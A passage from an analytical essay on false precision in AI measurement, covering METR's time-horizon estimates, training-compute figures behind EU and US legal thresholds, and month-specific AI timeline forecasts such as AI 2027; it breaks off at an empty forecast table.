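For Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the original chart, METR gave a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Its tasks could support that lower bound, but not an estimate in hours and minutes. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires tasks it usually passes and longer ones it usually fails. METR had few tasks above eight hours and none above 30. When a model passes most of the long tasks, there is little evidence of where it would usually fail, so the estimate depends on how far the analyst trusts the shape of the fitted curve. That shape is affected by things like careless failures on short tasks.

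Longer tasks would help, but they are harder to define because many can be split into shorter ones. Cotra points out that a team can divide up a month of software work, whereas one person has to debug a failing test because each step depends on the last. A school test with a hundred sums may take an hour but contain nothing harder than a thirty-second problem. If most long projects are like that, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, and its horizon would have no meaningful upper limit. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully hold, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

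METR raises a similar problem with very long horizons. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can do a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project with none. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so they can't be used to choose between these meanings. More data of the same sort would not reduce this uncertainty, because it is about how the horizon is defined.

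Even at short lengths, a time horizon is specific to a kind of task. METR found horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it. Price should be a decent guide to how long an engineer would need, and METR's author admits not knowing why it didn't predict the models' success.

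### Whether the trend survives

METR's main defence is its trend. The January note gives two numbers that mattered more than any one model's time horizon: the long-run doubling time of six to seven months, and 2030, the year that trend reaches tasks of one working month.

The defence relies on METR fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. If all the human times were too short by the same factor k, correcting them would add log k to every point, which would raise the line without changing its slope. Even a tenfold error would shift the forecast date by only 3.3 doubling times, or a little under two years.

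Errors that grow with task length change the slope of the trend line only slightly if the line covers a wide enough range. METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. If each true time were proportional to the recorded time raised to the power 1.1, the longest tasks would be out by a factor of 2.5 relative to the shortest, but the doubling time would fall only from 7 months to about 6.4. An error confined to the long tasks would affect recent estimates more, because recent models differ from one another mainly on those tasks. Most of the long tasks lack human times, and Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has warned that a systematic error in their lengths could distort the apparent acceleration during 2025.

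When METR adopted its larger task set in January 2026, its estimate of the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. This match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It reused its old estimates for those models, which anchor the early end of the trend line.

ErnestScribbler's post, from November 2026, is a more direct test. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. The post instead carries the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, including for tasks that no human completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, putting Opus 4.5's anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours.

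This is good evidence for METR's defence, but ErnestScribbler acknowledges one gap. If METR assigned its stronger engineers to its harder tasks, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the slope is wrong. Testing this requires data on which engineers attempted which tasks, which ErnestScribbler asks METR to provide.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026 they replaced it with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to follow the data, and used the same curve for all 26 AI models in the dataset. One version also used item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together. Their curve is close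 to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so half-hour tasks in this set are hardly more difficult for an AI than two-minute ones.

Progress through the flat stretch therefore takes less improvement than METR's chart suggests. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both jumps are tenfold and look the same on the chart. The flat stretch also makes a 50% crossing hard to place, since the success rate barely changes along it. Among six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals, so METR's reassurance about reasonable alternatives does not hold for those models. For the strongest models, the methods give nearly the same estimates. On families held out of the fitting, both new versions beat a logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12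 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures.

The item-response version also gives each model an ability score that makes no reference to minutes. When rescaled, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the improved horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability on its tasks while labelling the result as time. On that reading, the unit is doubtful, but the order of the models is sound, and so is the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge.

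A stable slope in past data doesn't establish how the horizon will grow in the future. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four different growth curves to METR's data. The curves fit about equally well and are similar over the past, but their forecasts differ greatly. Forecasts also depend on which period is used to estimate the trend. A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while a doubling every four months, which is roughly what METR's newer data give, multiplies it by 8. That gap is far larger than any in ErnestScribbler's variations, and forecasters who extend the trend have to choose between the two rates.

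### The November 2026 update

METR updated the chart on November 20, 2026, with new tasks. In the update's title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks are more open-ended, and METR estimates that some would take people far longer than any in the old set. The update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

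The decimal in the 3.6-month doubling time is only slightly more defensible than the minutes in a horizon. A tenth of a month is about three days, and if the variations that ErnestScribbler tried on the older data are any guide, reasonable changes of method could move the estimate to anywhere between 3.2 and 4.0 months. Over a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase and one of 4 months means an eightfold increase, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in where the trend line starts. METR has also had the most trouble getting human times for very long tasks, so the lengths of those tasks probably depend heavily on estimates.

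The open-ended tasks were meant to test whether progress on work a program can mark carries over to work that takes judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results make a single horizon for "AI" harder to defend, because a model may be far ahead on one kind of eight-hour task and useless on another.

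### Horizons measured inside companies

A day later, the technology writer Ramez Naam made that objection with numbers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about how AI performs on work inside the two companies. For the same models at 80% success, Naam found that the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

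A gap this large does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. METR had already warned in its January note that its tasks are cleaner than real work and need less background knowledge, and that horizons differ between domains by factors of up to 100. It also said that a given horizon does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to an AI, since some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Naam's comparison counts against reading the chart as the length of office job that an AI can take over, which is how many people read it.

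Naam's ratios also have a precision problem. The numerator of each is a METR horizon estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. It also uses the 80% level, where METR's alternative curves differed by a factor of two for Opus 4.6. The denominators come from two companies whose tasks and standards of success probably differ.

If each half of a ratio could be wrong by a factor of two, independently of the other, the errors combine to a factor of about 2.7. The 33 could then be anything from 12 to 88, and the difference between 33 and 41 would not show whether Google's internal work is harder for AI than OpenAI's. Errors of that size would not erase a gap of more than tenfold, but a larger error might. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, which could turn 33 into roughly 3 or 330, depending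 on the direction of the error. Naam gives ratios of 111 and 114 for the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress, and the third digit in those ratios is certainly spurious.

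## Training compute estimates and the legal thresholds that rest on them

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas time horizons and benchmark scores describe what a finished model can do. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The European Union places extra duties on the makers of models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and California does the same above 10²⁶. But many leading developers do not publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it, often to two significant digits, even though the true value could be several times larger or smaller.

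### Counting operations and counting chips

A language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text in short pieces called tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more. That makes six per parameter for every token:

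training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are sparse and use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. For those, the research group Epoch AI counts only the parameters in use, as it explains in *Estimation*, the guide to its public database of AI models. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct count is 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Someone who used the total number of parameters would get 9 × 10²⁵, which is 31 times too high and above the threshold. Some papers also count a multiplication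 followed by an addition as one operation where Epoch counts two, so a reader who misses the difference is off by a factor of two.

The hardware method requires no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in a number format common in training. Over 90 days, 100,000 of them could perform at most 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations. At 25% utilisation they would perform 1.9 × 10²⁶, and at 50%, 3.8 × 10²⁶. (Rounding the peak speed to 1,000 trillion turns the 3.8 into 3.9.)

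Epoch gives 30% to 50% as the typical range of utilisation for large runs, so a guess within that range can be wrong by a factor of 1.7. Epoch therefore prefers to count operations when it knows enough about the model. Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B to use both methods. It reported 30.84 million H100 hours and utilisation of 38% to 43%, which gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10% to 24% more than the estimate from counting operations. Estimates for a well-documented model are therefore good to roughly one significant figure, with the second digit depending on the method.

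The error in a compute estimate grows quickly when developers document less of the training. MedBERT's developers reported that they trained the medical language model for a week on one chip, but not which number format they used. Epoch notes that the number format alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

### Estimates for undisclosed models

Epoch labels each record in its database by how uncertain it is, and intends each label to represent a 90% interval. A "Confident" record should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31. A record is Confident if the developer reports the compute, parameters and data directly, or if only the utilisation has to be guessed. It is Speculative if the estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for things the developer never disclosed.

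Epoch's example of a Speculative record is OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023. The database gives its training compute as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate that relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. The two significant digits imply a precision of about 5%, but a factor of 31 either way gives a nearly thousandfold range, from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. That range is probably too wide for compute itself, since the label describes whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and data size is least certain. Even if the error is only a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁵, which includes the European threshold.

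On its graphs, Epoch AI marks Speculative models with a small question mark to warn users against treating the data as very precise. The same page describes those records as accurate within a factor of 30, while the guide says 31. Both are roundings of 10 to the power of 1.5, which is 31.6, and the difference is undetectable in practice. People who quote the figure tend to leave out the question mark, as they do with METR's intervals.

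When even the training hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off how much compute would normally produce the undisclosed model's scores. For a study of Chinese AI, Epoch estimated the compute of 11 models this way, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and called the results "more speculative than most other estimates". A developer with unusually efficient methods will appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch also tells users to exclude these estimates from any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume that relationship. For the same reason, researchers cannot use them to test whether a compute threshold identifies capable models.

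### The thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Threshold | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP, an indicative figure | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, model with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOP | The same dates |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
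| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Rescinded in January 2025 |

In Europe, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to match the capabilities of the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may argue that its model is not that capable, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

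California's rule has no such flexibility. The statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train, with no margin for error. All developers of such models must publish transparency reports, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions by January 1, 2027. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, as IRMI notes. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded, required developers to report to the government on models above 10²⁶ operations.

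The lower European threshold shows how rough these thresholds are. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission's consultation draft proposed 10²² FLOP for general-purpose models, while the final guidelines use 10²³. The Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that several of its sample models, built for research by academic groups and nonprofits, did not represent the models it wanted to cover.

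### What the Commission counts, and how exactly

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. The allowance exists partly because providers must estimate compute before training starts. Yet the Commission also asks for the figure in notifications to have two significant digits, and gives 2.3 × 10²⁵ as an example. A 30% margin around that figure runs from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵, so its second digit is spurious by the test used for METR's minutes.

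There is a good reason to keep the second digit of 1.4. Rounding to 1 would add an error of 29%, almost as large as the whole margin of error, and would move a model from clearly above the threshold to exactly on it. The Commission also expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, which helps a reader more than dropping a digit would. One of the Commission's own worked examples is harder to defend. It gives 1.663 × 10²³ FLOP for a model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, and the summary list prints the same result as 1.6, although 1.663 rounds to 1.7.

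The 30% covers errors of measurement, but the definition of training compute can matter as much. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It need not count:

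- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- safety tests and other evaluations
- failed experiments that taught the developers something
- training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from, a technique called distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁴ to generate synthetic data for it. If the data stay private, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the developer has to notify the Commission. If the data are public, the compute used to generate them doesn't count, so the same model totals 8 × 10²⁴ and requires no notification. The distillation rule can have a larger effect, because a small model may get much of its ability from a model that took ten times as much compute to train.

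California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data. A single model can therefore have different legally correct compute totals under EU and California law, and more accurate measurement would not remove the difference.

### When a factor of two matters

A twofold error can change a model's legal status only if the estimate is within a factor of two of a threshold. The table applies this to the examples above.

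| Model or training run | Estimate (FLOP) | Half to double | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model with public synthetic data | 8 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Unclear | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 to 4.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 to 7.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 100,000 H100s for 90 days, 25% utilisation | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 9.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Unclear |
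| The same, 50% utilisation | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 to 7.7 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Llama 3.1 405B is far enough from both thresholds that neither a factor of two nor the choice of method affects its status. GPT-4 only just passes the European threshold, and with Epoch's full factor of 31 it could be below both or above both.

How often this matters depends on how models' compute estimates are distributed. If they were spread evenly between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ on a logarithmic scale, a factor-of-two error would make it unclear whether about 30% of the models exceeded the European threshold. With the Commission's 30% margin, the share would fall to about 13%, covering estimates between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵. Providers just under the threshold need not notify the Commission, but it expects them to monitor their compute closely in case later training takes the model over.

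Outsiders make the largest errors in estimating training compute. A developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, so OpenAI's own estimate for GPT-4 would be off by far less than a factor of 31. The legal duty depends on the actual compute, not the figure in Epoch's database, so the uncertainty matters more to anyone who wants to check whether a company has wrongly stayed silent. California's law directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

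### How many models will cross

Lawmakers also need to know how many models a threshold will cover. Epoch AI projects about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. It gives each projection an 80% interval that accounts for uncertainty about the price of computing power, the length of training runs and how compute is divided among models. The intervals do not account for the choice of scenario, which changes the count about eightfold.

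Another 2025 forecast also starts from Epoch's database. It uses past releases to model how future models will be distributed by training compute under several scenarios, then counts the models above each threshold. Its 90% interval for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Rounding the first interval to "100 to 300" would have lost no useful information, since its upper end is about three times its lower end. The main assumption is that the distribution will keep roughly its past shape as total compute grows. If developers use their new chips for a few very large training runs, or for serving users, fewer models will exceed the thresholds.

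By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10²⁵, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, or slightly more than one a month. Reaching the low end of the forecast, 103 models by the end of 2028, would require only a modest acceleration, to about 1.7 a month from then on. Reaching the high end, 306, would take 6.6 a month. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold in the coming months. Even 20 in half a year would be 3.3 a month, well inside the forecast range.

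People disagree even about how many existing models exceed the 10²⁶ threshold. In an explainer on SB 53, Brookings says that no model does and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" beyond current models. The second claim cannot be right, since by Meta's published figures a 2024 model came within a factor of three of the threshold. Epoch estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, had already passed it. Any count at this level relies largely on estimates for models whose training compute is undisclosed, so errors in those estimates also affect the count.

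### A filter or a measure of risk

Critics object that even an accurate compute figure is a poor proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and distillation gives small models abilities that their compute totals do not reflect. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech, even though that is ten times the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also pose catastrophic risks in future.

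Defenders reply that the threshold is a filter for deciding, with little effort, which models deserve a closer look. The Commission argues that listing every capability that matters is not feasible, while compute is a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily and know in advance. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53's author defended 10²⁶ on the grounds that companies training at this scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars and can afford to comply. Like a voting age, the threshold is a practical cutoff and does not imply that danger begins at exactly 10²⁶ operations.

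The legal thresholds are not spuriously precise, because a threshold is a choice and a power of ten doesn't imply any finer precision. They can still cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and the EU's design handles this problem better than SB 53's. The Commission can regulate a dangerous model below the threshold and exempt a harmless one above it. When it considers a request for exemption, it takes into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP can be treated differently from one trained with 10²⁶. SB 53 has no equivalent way to cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below its threshold, however capable the model may be.

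A filter also stops being useful if it no longer separates leading models from the rest. If the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year, a factor-of-two error equals six months of growth, and leaving a threshold unchanged for three years equals a factor-of-64 error. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher European threshold and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supports revising it. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but by April it had not committed to a change.

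The threshold could instead be defined relative to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of it. In the 2025 forecast of 103 to 306 models, the median estimates of how many models such a rule would cover stay between 14 and 16 a year through 2028. But the company behind the largest run usually has not disclosed its compute. Unless regulators could compel disclosure, the threshold would depend on an outside estimate that might be several times too high or too low.

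## Forecasts that date advanced AI to the month

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s was also based on training compute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody would be able to pay for it. Her median date was 2052. More recent forecasters give a month as well as a year, and one has moved a forecast by a single month in response to new evidence. The inputs to these forecasts are far too uncertain to support that level of precision.

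### Cotra's compute forecast

Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that the report might well contain errors and asked people not to share it by posting only the key graphics.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, explains how the forecast worked. Cotra made several guesses at the computation required to train advanced AI, based on quantities such as the processing power of a human brain, and took a weighted average. She then projected the growth of "effective compute", which is the amount of computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the required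 amount.

Cotra's forecast depended much more on how fast effective compute would grow than on how much of it advanced AI would require. Critics mostly attacked the guesses at the requirement, one of which was the total computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history, but the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out. Cotra had algorithms becoming about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%. Mainly because of this difference, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year with Epoch's figures, compared with 3.6-fold with Cotra's. It had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's figures into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

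Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her stated uncertainty did not cover the error, because the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She also said that she would have given meaningfully different probabilities in 2020 if asked on a different day. One reader calculated that the new probabilities implied nearly 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and then only 1 point a year, which the reader found a surprisingly sharp drop. Cotra replied that some drop made sense because a boom in AI spending could not last forever, but that the numbers would probably shift if she thought about them more.

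### AI 2027 and its curve

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by month scenario of how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027, in which a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. Nearly a million people visited its website within weeks. The group presented the scenario as a plausible path, and Eli Lifland, one of the main forecasters, had a median date of 2030. An appendix described the simulations behind the dates.

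In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of those simulations and their code. Much of it concerns one curve. The simulations start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and ask when it will be long enough for a superhuman coder. In about 40% of the runs, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then

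time for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

If the first doubling of the horizon takes time T and each later doubling takes a fraction a less time than the one before, the total time for n doublings approaches T/a as n grows. With T at 4.5 months and a at 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

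The accelerating curve also reduces how much forecasters' disagreements change the predicted date. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while a fellow forecaster thought six weeks would be enough. That 80-fold difference would move the date by 28 months if the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months, but moves it by less than eight on the accelerating curve. The date also depends on the rate of acceleration. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the ten-year horizon would arrive 14 months later. Yet the original simulations used exactly 10% in every accelerating run.

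The project's next model has a similar parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling becomes. According to METR's January 2026 note, changing this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on what its value should be.

titotal found other problems. The appendix described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench to estimate when AI would match the best human researchers, but the code did not use the fit. It used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves. A widely shared graph showed a curve that the model had not produced. And titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's data of the time, with almost equal success. By 2030 one of them reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

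Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, apologized for the graph and withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration. They defended using judgement on RE-Bench because an unconstrained fit levels off at a score of 0.5, although METR's reference solutions already score 1.0. They also maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. An updated model, which Lifland had released shortly before the critique, had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a chance of about 25% to 40% by the end of 2027. Lifland at first wrote that the critique would not move their median significantly, but later edited the reply to say that it plausibly would.

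### A flawed model or a hunch

The two sides also disagreed about whether such a model is worth publishing. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on a "shoddy toy model" and advised making plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that theirs was the least bad model available, and that publishing it showed where their dates came from and allowed others to correct it.

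Another defender argued that nobody can avoid relying on a model. Someone who dismisses *AI 2027* and carries on as before is acting on an unstated, unchecked forecast that little will change. There may also be no plan that works under every forecast, at least in government, because the best policy if advanced AI arrives in three years may differ greatly from the best policy if it arrives in thirty.

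A commenter on the reply was more critical, arguing that forecasters who choose a curve that is very sensitive to its parameters, and then choose parameters that feel right, might as well draw the graph by hand. Readers learn what some well-informed people believe, which has some value, but mistake it for an extrapolation from data. Lifland said he had tried not to tune the parameters to fit his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent.

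Cotra's forecast is good evidence for the defenders. She had written down each input, so Crox could replace the wrong ones and show how the forecast changed, which nobody can do with a hunch. This argument supports publishing the inputs and the calculation, but it gives no reason to trust the resulting month.

### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* made many predictions that people can check, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, have used them as another way to forecast. They calculate a pace for each prediction, which is 100% if events are on schedule and 50% if they are moving half as fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, they put the overall pace at 58% to 66% when they averaged over categories of predictions. The mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but they consider the category figures a better guide.

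The project converts a pace into a date by stretching the scenario. *AI 2027* started in April 2025 and, on the project's reckoning, reached automated coding at the start of 2027, which is 1.75 years. The forecast date is therefore

2025.25 + 1.75 / pace

| How the authors averaged | Pace | Automated coding arrives |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest | 58% | April 2028 |
| By category, highest | 66% | November 2027 |
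| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | About August 2027 |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% | About May 2027 |

The same predictions and outcomes thus give dates eleven months apart. The formula also assumes that progress will stay at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and when they allowed for this, their estimate for the explosive phase, which the scenario places in 2027, moved from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

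Individual grades also depend on the choice of comparison. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model that reached the milestone on the scenario's schedule, but at only 66% of the pace in the mistaken graph, which many more people had seen. The grade for AI's effect on research speed was low mainly because the authors had since decided they had overestimated that effect at the start.

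By August the authors put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Their worst miss was on a survey measure of public attention to AI. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of them accepted that public attention has no bearing on how fast AI improves and that perhaps they should have left it out, which would have made the forecast date earlier.

### Three numbers and a date

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project previously dated this milestone by extending METR's time horizons, which required assumptions about how long a horizon was enough and how sharply growth would accelerate. The project now prefers uplift, the ratio of how fast engineers at AI companies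 work with AI to how fast they would work without it.

Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x when the automated coder arrives. The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives an arrival date of May 2028.

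Nobody has measured any of the three inputs well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound for current uplift. That figure comes from a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x, a range METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average answer of 4x. The AI Futures Project has said that it has "lots of uncertainty about the absolute level" of uplift.

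The doubling time comes largely from the same company's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the part above 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The model in the second survey was unusually strong for its date, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. The two surveys aren't quite comparable, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Subtracting 1 also magnifies errors in the earlier figure. If that figure had been 1.5x, the uncorrected doubling time would have been 2.7 months. Lifland and colleagues note that staff probably overestimate uplift, but that this distorts the trend only if the bias has changed. Kokotajlo uses 5 months, partly in deference to two colleagues who think the true figure is longer.

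The table shows the dates that follow from these inputs, with the target kept at 20x.

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 2.7 | May 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

The dates span three years, but the first and last rows are extremes, and Kokotajlo has reasons for choosing values between them. The target affects the date less. Raising it to 32x, the median in the project's full model, delays the May 2028 date by only three and a half months, because the date depends on the logarithm of the target.

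To get the date right to within a month either way, Kokotajlo would need to know that current uplift is between about 1.87x and 2.15x, and know the doubling time to within a week. The uplift estimates he cites span a much wider range.

### One model, three forecasters

The full model allows for changes in computing power, research staff and AI's own contribution to research. It can also set the date by time horizons or by the leading company's revenue, and each author weights the three methods differently. All three authors then adjust the result by judgement. These were their forecasts in August 2026:

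| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
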